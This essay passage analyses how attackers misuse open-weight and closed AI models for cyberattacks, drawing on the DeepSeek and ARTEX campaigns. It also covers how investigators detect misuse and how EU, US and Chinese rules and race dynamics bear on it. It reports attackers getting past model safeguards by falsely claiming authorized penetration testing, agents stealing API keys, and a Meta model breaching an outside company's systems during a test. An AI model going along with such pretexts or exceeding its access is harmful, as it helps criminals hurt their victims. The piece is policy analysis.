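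The evidence is much clearer in a case from earlier in 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained the files of a Chinese-speaking hacker based in Zhuhai. The hacker had connected DeepSeek to Hermes Agent, an open-source harness, and sent it orders through the messaging app Telegram. The configuration files show that the harness reached the model through DeepSeek's official API, so the attacks would have worked the same way if DeepSeek had never published its weights.

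Unit 42 could recover no further instructions for many of DeepSeek's actions. In a session on 7 May, DeepSeek tried a published exploit against the program Langflow and concluded that hardly any of the 84 installations it had found were exploitable. It then searched for a better target and chose n8n, a program for automating routine tasks, with more than 25,000 installations in China. It checked a sample of these and found three running vulnerable versions, but the exploit needed an upload form that did not require a login, and DeepSeek could not find one.

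None of the attacks DeepSeek ran on its own fully compromised a target. The hacker's manual attacks were more successful, taking data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. A closed model may have helped with the manual attacks. The hacker had given Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, full access to the folders where the exploits were developed, but had turned off its local records, so Unit 42 could not verify what it did. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had blocked requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) covered the findings at the end of July, before most of the known ARTEX attacks.

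The FBI's explanation for DeepSeek's popularity is that attackers liked its balance of ability and low cost, and saw no guardrails when they described their work as penetration testing. A hosted model can have all of these qualities, so this explanation also has little to do with private use. An attacker who can get help just by calling the work a test doesn't need to alter the weights.

Some attackers use hosted models without paying for them. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes attacks that Amazon recorded on decoy systems in October and early November. In the largest campaign, ARTEX agents stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI models, and the attackers used those keys to run the agents that searched for more keys. Stolen keys give criminals much of the anonymity of a private model without needing their own hardware, until the owner or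 the AI company notices.

Ding and Anderson mention the attacks in 14 countries when explaining why hackers like open weights. The attacks are good evidence that hackers like DeepSeek, but the known facts fit the use of a hosted service with weak safeguards at least as well as the use of a private copy. If VAPOR PANDA used such a service, the problem was a less regulated developer rather than an open release. Open weights would still limit DeepSeek's ability to stop the misuse, because a hacker it banned could switch to a private copy of the same model.

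### Attackers who combine models

Many attackers use both open and closed models. CrowdStrike examined four hacking groups active between May and August 2026, working in Chinese, Russian, Indonesian, and a mix of Spanish and English. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with some of DeepSeek's open-weight models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of a WIRED report. The group that worked in Spanish and English broke into at least 15 Argentine health organisations.

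All four groups got around the models' safeguards, often by claiming they had permission to test the systems they were attacking. GTG-1002 had made a similar claim a year earlier. Even the two less skilled groups compromised several targets, so the models, or the harnesses around them, may have made up for some missing expertise.

These groups count against the claim that attackers always pick the least guarded model that is good enough. They could have used only DeepSeek, but did much of their work with Claude, which is better guarded and more expensive. Perhaps DeepSeek was not good enough for parts of the work, or Claude's safeguards were so easy to bypass with prompts that they made little difference. Charles Li, TeamT5's chief analyst, says hackers want Western models but have to put much more effort into bypassing their guardrails. The effort seems to have been worthwhile for these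 groups.

The security company Deepwatch found attackers in another campaign, against the US government, using DeepSeek V4-Pro for reasoning and Claude Code to carry out commands. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so DeepSeek may have been the only model involved, with Anthropic supplying just the harness. It could therefore be a mistake to count this as misuse of a closed model.

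### How the cases came to light

Anyone who compares the number of open and closed cases has to consider how investigators learned of them.

| Attacker | Model | How investigators found out |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Users doing possible biological weapons work | Claude | Anthropic monitored its own service |
| Hacking start-up | ChatGPT | The start-up left screenshots on a public shared drive |
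| Four groups, May to August 2026 | Mostly Claude, some DeepSeek | The groups left their servers open |
| Hacker in Zhuhai | Mainly DeepSeek, through its API | The hacker's AI agent put the hacker's own files online |
| VAPOR PANDA | Mainly DeepSeek, access unclear | The group's ARTEX controller exposed its records |
| Groups tracked by TeamT5 | DeepSeek, in one case only probably | TeamT5 obtained scripts and logs |

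Developers of closed models can monitor their users, but when an attacker runs an open model privately, investigators have only what they leave behind with victims or on badly secured servers. A victim's logs often contain the attacker's commands but no record of which model wrote them. TeamT5 acknowledges that it cannot always identify the model.

This difference can hide a large amount of misuse. The number of attacks can be estimated from the number that investigators know about:

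*estimated attacks = known attacks ÷ share of attacks detected*

Suppose investigators know of 20 attacks that used closed models and 20 that used private copies of open ones. If they detect 50% of attacks with closed models but only 5% of those with private copies of open models (both rates are invented), the actual totals are 40 and 400.

But the figure of 400 comes entirely from the invented 5%. If the true rate were 50%, there would be 40 attacks of each kind, and the 20 known cases would look the same. A lack of known cases is not evidence of hidden misuse, and no investigation could disprove a theory that treats it as evidence.

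Researchers could estimate detection rates by comparing independent lists of attacks. Suppose two security companies each find 20 attacks that used open models, and only two attacks are on both lists. Each company has found a tenth of the other's attacks, which suggests that each finds about a tenth of all attacks and that there were roughly 200 in total (20 × 20 ÷ 2). If both companies tend to find the same careless attackers, their lists will overlap more and the estimated total will be too low. The Zhuhai case was a similar overlap, since OpenAI had disabled the suspected account before Unit 42 shared what it knew. One match is too few to calculate a rate, but it suggests that OpenAI's monitoring catches some of what outsiders later find.

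Closed developers do not see all misuse of their models either. The hacker in Zhuhai sent requests to Claude and GPT models through another company's servers to make them harder to trace, and a criminal using a stolen key looks like a paying customer. DeepSeek could also look for hackers on its own service, but the public would learn of them only if it published what it found.

Exposed servers give a fairer comparison, because they reveal an attacker's model whether it is open or closed. The four groups that CrowdStrike studied mostly used Claude, whereas the FBI found that DeepSeek dominated on attackers' copies of ARTEX. The difference may come partly from timing, since ARTEX appeared only in July and three of the four months CrowdStrike covered were before attackers are known to have used it. It may also come from who uses ARTEX, which a Chinese engineer developed. Exposed servers also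 overrepresent careless attackers, and someone who runs a model privately is probably more careful with their files.

Serious damage is harder to hide than the use of a model. A hospital whose computers stop working knows that someone has attacked it, so if many attackers were secretly using models to cause harm, attacks by unknown means should eventually rise. Attacks that CrowdStrike attributes to AI agents did rise, from about 45 in September to 126 by late October. Part of the increase may come from analysts learning to recognize ARTEX, and the totals do not separate open models from closed ones.

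### What a first terrorist attack would reveal

The cases above are mostly espionage and theft. An attack meant to kill or terrorise large numbers of people would matter more, and both sides would probably claim it as proof. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock and colleagues, 2026), written for Harvard's Belfer Center, examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to the first major terrorist attack that uses AI. It covers hacking, biology and chemistry, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove wrong. Making predictions before an attack is useful because afterwards it is easy to find a lesson that suits one's own views.

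The dispute over open weights depends on a narrower set of facts that investigators could try to establish after any such attack, whether or not the nine predictions come true:

- If the attackers used a private copy of an open model after well-guarded models had refused to help, this would be strong evidence that open release was the problem.
- If they used an open-weight model through its developer's own service, the developer's weak safeguards would be more to blame than the published weights.
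- If they jailbroke a closed model that was more capable than any open one, the attack would support the view that frontier developers are the larger danger.
- If they used stolen weights or had help from an employee, this would support Sanfilippo's concern about leaks and insiders.
- If the model told them little that they could not have found elsewhere, the attack would be weak evidence against either kind of model.

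Real attackers might fit several of these descriptions, as the four groups that combined Claude and DeepSeek did. A single attack would be weak evidence of which kind of model criminals usually prefer, although it could do more harm than all the known cases together.

The evidence from such an attack might also be incomplete. If the attackers used a closed model, its developer would probably still have records of their requests. But if they ran an open model on their own machine and then destroyed the machine, investigators might never learn whether the attackers used a model, or which one.

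## What rules reach the developers of open-weight models

Investigators may never learn that a criminal ran a private copy of an open-weight model, and the model's developer cannot withdraw the copy. Rules for open weights must therefore work before release, or limit who can download and run the weights afterwards. The European Union goes furthest, with a law that requires developers to test the most powerful models whether or not they publish the weights. The US government runs a voluntary testing programme that excludes open-weight models. China has proposed export licences for the weights of its strongest models, but plans to grant them automatically for open releases.

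### The European Union

The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, including by offering its weights for download, wherever the company is based. Developers of most such models have only light duties, such as writing technical documentation, and those who publish their weights under a free licence are exempt from some of these.

That exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual calculations. Developers of these models must test them, including by having people try to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and, since August 2026, has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

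Some Chinese models probably fall under these duties. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold.

The EU AI Act sets no threshold that a model must meet on hacking or biology risks, so a developer can test a model, take some precautions and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The Commission can order a model off the market, but that would not delete the copies people had already downloaded. A Chinese company with no office and few paying customers in Europe might also ignore a fine.

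### The United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies that train models above it and earn more than $500 million a year must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law has no exemption for open weights. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties on large developers from 1 January 2027.

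SB 53 makes a company's promises enforceable but lets the company write them. Even so, the largest American developers now have some legal duties on misuse, while their smaller competitors have none.

The law probably reaches no Chinese developer yet. According to ChinaTalk, no Chinese model released by 20 October 2026 had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP, by Epoch AI's estimates. This is partly because China is short of chips and partly because of how its companies design their models. Many use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which saves computing. A common rule of thumb is:

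*training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training data*

A model can be among the largest in the world and still fall well below California's compute threshold. The name of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates that it has 2.4 trillion parameters and uses 95 billion of them at a time. If Alibaba trained it on 30 trillion tokens (an invented figure), the training would have used about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Alibaba would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

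The federal government's programme covers even less. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release. 新华网's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, says the White House showed AI companies its framework for these reviews on 4 August. Developers of closed American models are to submit them voluntarily if benchmarks show "state-of-the-art" hacking ability. Open-weight models are exempt at first, although the government may add them if their abilities increase sharply. The White House did not plan to publish the framework, and companies may interpret "state-of-the-art" differently.

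The Chinese agency was relaying American media reports based on unnamed sources, but MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also understands the programme to exclude open weights. He attributes this partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new start-up lobby, the Little Tech Association, against possible restrictions on Chinese open models. He thinks the campaign went too far, because a good argument against banning open models doesn't justify leaving them untested.

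MacCarthy cites Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got into an outside company's systems during a misconfigured test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2, and he sees no reason why publishing them should exempt it from the same scrutiny. The incident was not misuse, but his argument applies even more strongly to misuse. Meta could still correct version 1.1 after release, but it could not undo a mistake in version 1.2 once the weights were public.

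Critics reply that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. But testers can remove the refusals themselves and measure how dangerous the model is without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the altered model is too dangerous, the developer can filter its training data or withhold the weights. MacCarthy instead answers that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, for example by fine-tuning them. This reply is weak, since a closed developer can refuse to offer fine-tuning.

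MacCarthy also considers the programme "voluntary in name only", because a company that refuses to cooperate risks export controls or some other intervention. That threat is credible against a company like Anthropic, which sells access to its models from the United States, but much less so against a Chinese company that has already released its weights.

### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The Commerce Ministry gave misuse as one of its reasons, warning in a statement reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) that non-state groups could use AI-generated malicious code against infrastructure, defence and government systems. The public could comment until 15 November,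 and the law firm Akin still described the changes as a proposal on 20 November.

Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the terms. The ministries would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to evade detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They would require a licence to export the weights, source code or architecture of a large model that meets any one of three conditions:

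- its developer used at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) gives a narrower version, in which the size threshold applies only to models trained on "important data", such as data that could endanger national security if it leaked. *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, is probably right to treat training on such data as a separate reason for needing a licence. It says that a model exempt from one entry is not automatically exempt from the other.

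The draft defines "world-leading" vaguely, as a top-ten ranking. ChinaTalk reports that the ranking could be for overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and that the ministries don't specify whose ranking counts. A model could therefore need a licence because it was one of the ten safest, which would make little sense if the rule were designed only to prevent misuse. It makes more sense if, as ChinaTalk believes, the controls on frontier models mainly protect intellectual property and those on hacking tools mainly protect the state.

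Only four Chinese models had passed 2 trillion parameters by October, among them Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. GLM-5.3 has about 750 billion, well below the limit, although CAISI ranked it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. It might still need a licence under the top-ten condition or a separate entry on using AI to find software flaws.

A licence would hardly delay an open release. The Commerce Ministry says it will license open-sourcing automatically, so companies can basically export as soon as they report. Technology that is already public would need no licence. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish their largest models before the rules take effect. Serving foreign customers through an API or an app would also need no licence.

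These terms are stricter for the kind of release that carries less risk of misuse. A company would need an ordinary licence to give its weights to one foreign bank, and the ministry would know who had them, but approval would be automatic if the company gave the same weights to everyone, including criminals. The ministry has put openness ahead of control here, with the stated aim of supporting an open-source ecosystem.

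The ban on malicious-code technology is stricter, because the automatic licences apply only to restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. It is unclear whether the ban would cover a general-purpose model that can write exploits. Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that officials may consider whether a system is mainly meant for a sensitive use, which could exclude models sold as programming assistants.

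The larger omission is AI models that help people make biological weapons. The draft would ban exports of techniques that make pathogens more dangerous, but none of the AI entries Akin lists is about such models. Neither Akin nor the ministry's statement mentions a misuse test as a condition for a licence.

One part of the package has been binding since 16 October and requires companies to register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The form has a space for exports without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* relays a state media report of 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered and completed their open releases. Both had finished within six days of the rule's announcement, so registration seems to give the government a record of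 releases without delaying them for long.

| Jurisdiction | Misuse test before release | Treatment of open weights | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Required for models with systemic risk | Same testing duties as closed models | European Commission |
| California | Large developers must follow their own published framework | No exemption, but a high threshold | State attorney general |
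| US federal government | Voluntary, for the leading closed American models | Left out for now | Nobody directly, though export controls are an implied threat |
| China's export rules | None announced | Registration now; automatic licences proposed | Commerce Ministry |

### Restraint by Chinese developers

Some Chinese companies have done more than these rules require. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. Axios reports that the company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs and opened a website to disclose more than 2,400 software flaws its models had found, over 1,000 of them serious or critical by its own count. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control of the model once the weights were public.

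Three more companies restricted their releases in November. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its flagship, Qwen4-Max. Ding and Anderson present these decisions as a response to the draft export ban. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, gave a different reason that month, saying that models' hacking abilities, and soon their biological ones, would become strong enough to do real harm.

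The draft cannot explain Z.ai's delay, which came two months earlier. It may explain the later decisions, although Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights only 19 days after the ministries announced their proposal, which left little time to retrain a very large model. But the Commerce Ministry says it consulted the main companies beforehand, so Moonshot may have known about the proposal before it was announced. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to close Qwen4-Max, since customers who cannot download a model have to pay for access to it.

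The benefit of these reductions is uncertain. Xiaojian Li, the founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from the training data strikes a good balance between cost and effect, but that no current method can eliminate the risk. The most capable open-weight model for hacking, GLM-5.3, was already public by then. Ding and Anderson mention no similar step by DeepSeek, whose models appear in more of the known attacks than those of any other open-weight developer. Caution at Tencent and Moonshot does little to stop attackers who are content with DeepSeek's models.

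With respect to misuse risk, Chinese open-weight developers are still "less regulated" because no announced Chinese rule requires them to test for misuse before release. But the label is a poor guide to how they behave, and it does not distinguish them from American developers. A Chinese company must register the release of a world-leading model with its government, while an American company that publishes a model below California's threshold has no comparable duty.

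Developers can easily abandon voluntary restraint, and the next company to fall behind may decide that a more capable open model is the quickest way to win back users. Firmer rules may be coming in China, where the top economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. If those standards include a compulsory misuse test, it will no longer be accurate to call Chinese developers less regulated.

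China's government might also restrict open releases for reasons largely unrelated to preventing misuse. Charles Li of TeamT5 believes the government increasingly regards models with strong hacking abilities as strategic assets. If so, it may prefer to keep the best ones within China. Foreign criminals would then lose access to them, but the state-backed groups behind several of the known attacks would not.

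### Chips and computing power

The United States cannot order Chinese companies to test their models, but it can make those models harder to train. American rules have long barred companies based in China from buying the most advanced AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that these companies still seemed able to rent the same chips legally in data centres outside China, and that data centres in South-East Asia emerged to serve them.

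On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to close this gap. Under its new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre, or several linked ones, that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of a chip's speed. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also covers companies from about 20 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

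Reports differ on when the rule took effect. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) says it applied immediately. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says it was due to take effect on official publication on 19 November, the same date that Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) gives for its issue. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days from then to obtain a licence, so some Chinese companies may keep their current access until mid-February 2027.

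The limit is low enough to slow the training of a large new model. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that. At this rate, 750 H100s would need just over two years to perform 2 × 10²⁵ operations, the size of the largest Chinese training runs so far. But Chinese companies can also use domestic chips, smuggled ones, or several unlinked data centres that each stay under the limit.

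Enforcement has also been slow. ETV Bharat reports that in 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The criminal investigation was still open in November 2026.

The rule has almost no direct effect on attackers. Running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes eight H200s, about 1% of the limit, so a hacker who rents them will not trigger the rule. It also doesn't affect models whose weights are already public. Its effect on misuse depends on whether it delays future open models, and it may not delay those that, like GLM-5.3, are made by further training an existing base model.

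As a measure against misuse, the rule also fails to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. A Chinese company that filters dangerous biology out of its training data faces the same limit on computing power as one that publishes whatever it likes, and it cannot raise that limit by being careful. The rule's stated purpose is to stop companies from getting around existing chip restrictions.

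The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export model weights, but only those of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). BIS never enforced the rule, and the November rule formally repealed it.

### Disclosure, procurement and hosting sites

The Trump administration has also considered making American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. The Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, but it was unclear whether it was gaining support. The requirement would apply to companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent and says it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers.

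Disclosure would affect only lawful users. A ransomware gang would not disclose that it uses DeepSeek, and a company that drops Qwen out of embarrassment would not have used it for attacks. The officials' main concern seems to be that American businesses will come to depend on China, which may be a reasonable worry but is separate from misuse. Disclosure might reduce misuse indirectly if Chinese developers lost enough business to stop publishing weights, but companies that run their own copies often pay the developer nothing.

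Limits on what government agencies may buy or use would have the same weakness. They could protect official data and deny Chinese developers some prestige, but they would not apply to criminals. The US government has also been inconsistent. Hindustan Times reports that a US government website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

Duties on hosting sites would apply closer to the point of misuse than duties on developers. MacCarthy proposes that the United States ban models that fail a safety assessment and enforce the ban through cloud companies and websites such as Hugging Face. The journalist Tony Peng objects that published weights spread around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that governments ban many things that determined criminals can still get, and that driving a model underground makes it less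 attractive.

Each is right about a different kind of attacker. A state-backed hacking group can keep a copy on its own machines, so a ban would hardly inconvenience it. Someone with little skill who searches Hugging Face for a model without refusals would have to find a copy elsewhere, risk downloading malware with it, and run it without help from a large cloud company. In the earlier invented example, the open model added 36 successful attacks among 1,000 would-be attackers. If a ban deterred 60% of them, the open model would still add about 14, nearly three times as many as the closed model's 5.

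A ban would also take the model away from defenders, who are more likely than criminals to obey it. That loss is easier to justify for a model that helps people make biological weapons than for one that finds software flaws, because fewer defenders need the first kind.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Controls on chips can limit the training of large models, and controls on hosting sites can limit casual users' access, but both do little to stop a skilled attacker who already has a copy.

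### The June 2026 suspension

In June 2026 the US government used its export powers against closed models at almost the same time as a Chinese company released an open one. The US order, which Khawam dates to 12 June, required an export licence for foreign users. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

Some accounts date GLM-5.2's release to the day after the order, while CAISI gives 16 June. The two dates may refer to the launch of Z.ai's own service and the publication of the weights, which many developers do on separate days. The order came before both dates, so it was not a reaction to the Chinese release.

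The order showed the government's considerable power over a closed developer, whose models stayed off until the government lifted the restrictions. American officials could not have done the same to GLM-5.2, because copies would have remained in China even if they had ordered Hugging Face to remove the files.

The directive mostly harmed lawful users. It was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic's American customers lost access to the models, and security teams lost tools they used for defence. Attackers who had relied on Fable 5 could switch within days to GLM-5.2, which had weaker safeguards and no one monitoring its use.

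Switching to GLM-5.2 would have left them somewhat less capable, however, because it had built no complete exploits in government tests. The suspension deprived attackers who needed that skill of something no open-weight model yet offered. GLM-5.2 was probably good enough for phishing or for breaking into a badly maintained website.

The two governments also differed on what counts as an export. The US treated using a model over the internet as an export, even though the weights never left Anthropic's computers. Under China's draft, such use would not be an export, but transferring the weights would be, and approval would be automatic if the company released them publicly. Neither approach would have stopped a criminal from downloading GLM-5.2.

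## Whether slowing the frontier developers would raise or lower the danger

Criminals can download open-weight models like GLM-5.2, whose makers follow the lead of closed developers. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google slowed down, dangerous abilities might take longer to reach everyone, but defenders might also lose some of their head start over attackers. Which effect is larger depends mostly on whether open-weight developers would slow down too.

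### How a race can reduce safety

The argument that racing is dangerous has a well-known mathematical version. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *µ*. The team then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is

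*score = c − s*

and the team with the highest score wins, so precautions cost a team speed. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with an *e* of 0 does not mind who wins, while one with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

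Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε/µ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s × e* to it. In return, it accepts an extra risk of *ε* in the one case out of *n* in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the risk balance when

*s = µ ÷ (e × n)*

up to a maximum of 1. With two bitter rivals (*e* = 1) and *µ* = 1, each team takes half the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *µ* still at 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

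| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, and less enmity makes it less likely. The danger also falls as *µ* rises, because a team gains little by skimping on safety when skill mostly decides who wins. Surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities increases the danger. When every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, *e*. A leader that is 0.6 ahead of a bitter rival (*e* = 1) chooses a safety level of 0.6, and if the rival halves the gap, the leader's safety level falls to 0.3.

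The model of Armstrong and colleagues is about accidents, so it does not apply directly to misuse. In the model, a disaster ruins the team that causes it, which gives every team some reason to be careful. A company whose customer commits a crime may suffer much less than the victims do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates three reasons a company might race: it prefers early rewards to later ones, other people bear part of the harm, and a rival might take the prize. The fact that others bear part of the harm is probably a stronger reason to race when the danger is misuse than when it is an accident that would also destroy the company. The Armstrong model also ends when one team wins, whereas criminals can misuse any AI system that is good enough for their purpose, including one from the third-place developer.

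The argument also requires that safeguards slow a company down, and some do. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's new monitoring requires about 20% extra computing. If OpenAI added no processors, 100 days of work would take about 120. That monitoring is mainly for catching misbehaving models, but misuse testing also takes time, as it did when Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. A filter that a company adds while doing other work may hardly slow it down.

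Some experimental evidence suggests that competition makes people less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a game in which they chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often, and players also responded to what their opponent had just done. Their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, so the experiment is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is.

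A newer result complicates the claim that knowing about a rival's progress is dangerous. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms repeatedly choose how fast to advance while facing a common risk of disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low and won't race if it is high, but it is harder for both to hold back when they can't see each other's capabilities. The two models probably disagree because teams in the older one choose only once, so learning that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that have agreed to go slowly need to know that the other is keeping its word. Fudenberg and Koh's assumptions seem closer to the situation of OpenAI and Anthropic, which have watched each other for years.

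### Competitor clauses

Companies' safety policies account for the possibility of a race. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability before deploying it, and to have safeguards for a "Critical" model even during development. But OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company may adjust these requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

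OpenAI attaches conditions to this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Under these conditions, OpenAI cannot simply copy a careless competitor, but it judges its own added risk against a baseline that the competitor has already raised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's release raises the yearly number of serious attacks from 20 to 60, and that weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add two more. OpenAI could call that increase small because two is a smaller share of 60 than of 20. OpenAI also makes the judgement itself. Its Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, its leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees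 them. The clause may change, since the company has been rewriting the framework since August, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

Anthropic went further in February 2026 by removing its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. Armstrong and colleagues' formula predicts something close to this, since a developer with a comfortable lead can take more precautions than one with a rival just behind it.

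Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would find this out, or why anyone should expect it to stop. A promise that depends on a company's beliefs is harder for outsiders to check than one that depends on a test result.

### Pressure from open followers

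An open-weight release could easily meet the first part of OpenAI's clause, because no developer can keep comparable safeguards on weights that anyone can alter. GLM-5.3 might be an example, if OpenAI counts Z.ai as a frontier developer. One company's open release could then lead another company to weaken the safeguards on its closed model, which would add to the danger even if no criminal downloaded the open one.

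Followers also shorten the time a closed developer has to sell a model before a comparable one is free. A month of extra testing uses up a sixth of that time if open models trail by six months, and half if they trail by two. A shorter lead therefore gives the company a stronger reason to cut testing short.

Fast followers could also have the opposite effect. If others will soon match any lead, being first earns less money, so a company has less reason to take risks for it. This applies to companies that mainly want revenue, but not to people who think the first to build very powerful AI will win permanently. President Trump seems to be one of them. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins".

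However, the leading companies compete mainly with each other, not with open followers. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier and that others will find it hard to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic would still be racing each other if Z.ai and Moonshot stopped publishing weights.

### What a three-month pause would do

Suppose the leading developers would reach some dangerous hacking ability in January and open models trail by six months, so defenders have until July to prepare. If the leaders pause for three months, they reach it in April instead. How long defenders then have to prepare depends on the developers of open models.

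| | Closed models have the ability | Open models have it | Preparation window |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | January | July | 6 months |
| Pause, followers depend on copying | April | October | 6 months |
| Pause, followers advance independently | April | July | 3 months |

If the followers need to learn from the leaders' model, the pause delays them too, so attackers get the ability three months later and defenders lose no preparation time. If the followers make progress independently, attackers still get the ability in July, but defenders have only half as long to prepare.

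Real followers probably do some of both. Let *d* be the share of the leaders' delay that passes on to the followers. Then

*preparation window = lag − pause × (1 − d)*

and if half the delay passes on, open models arrive in mid-August and the window is 4.5 months.

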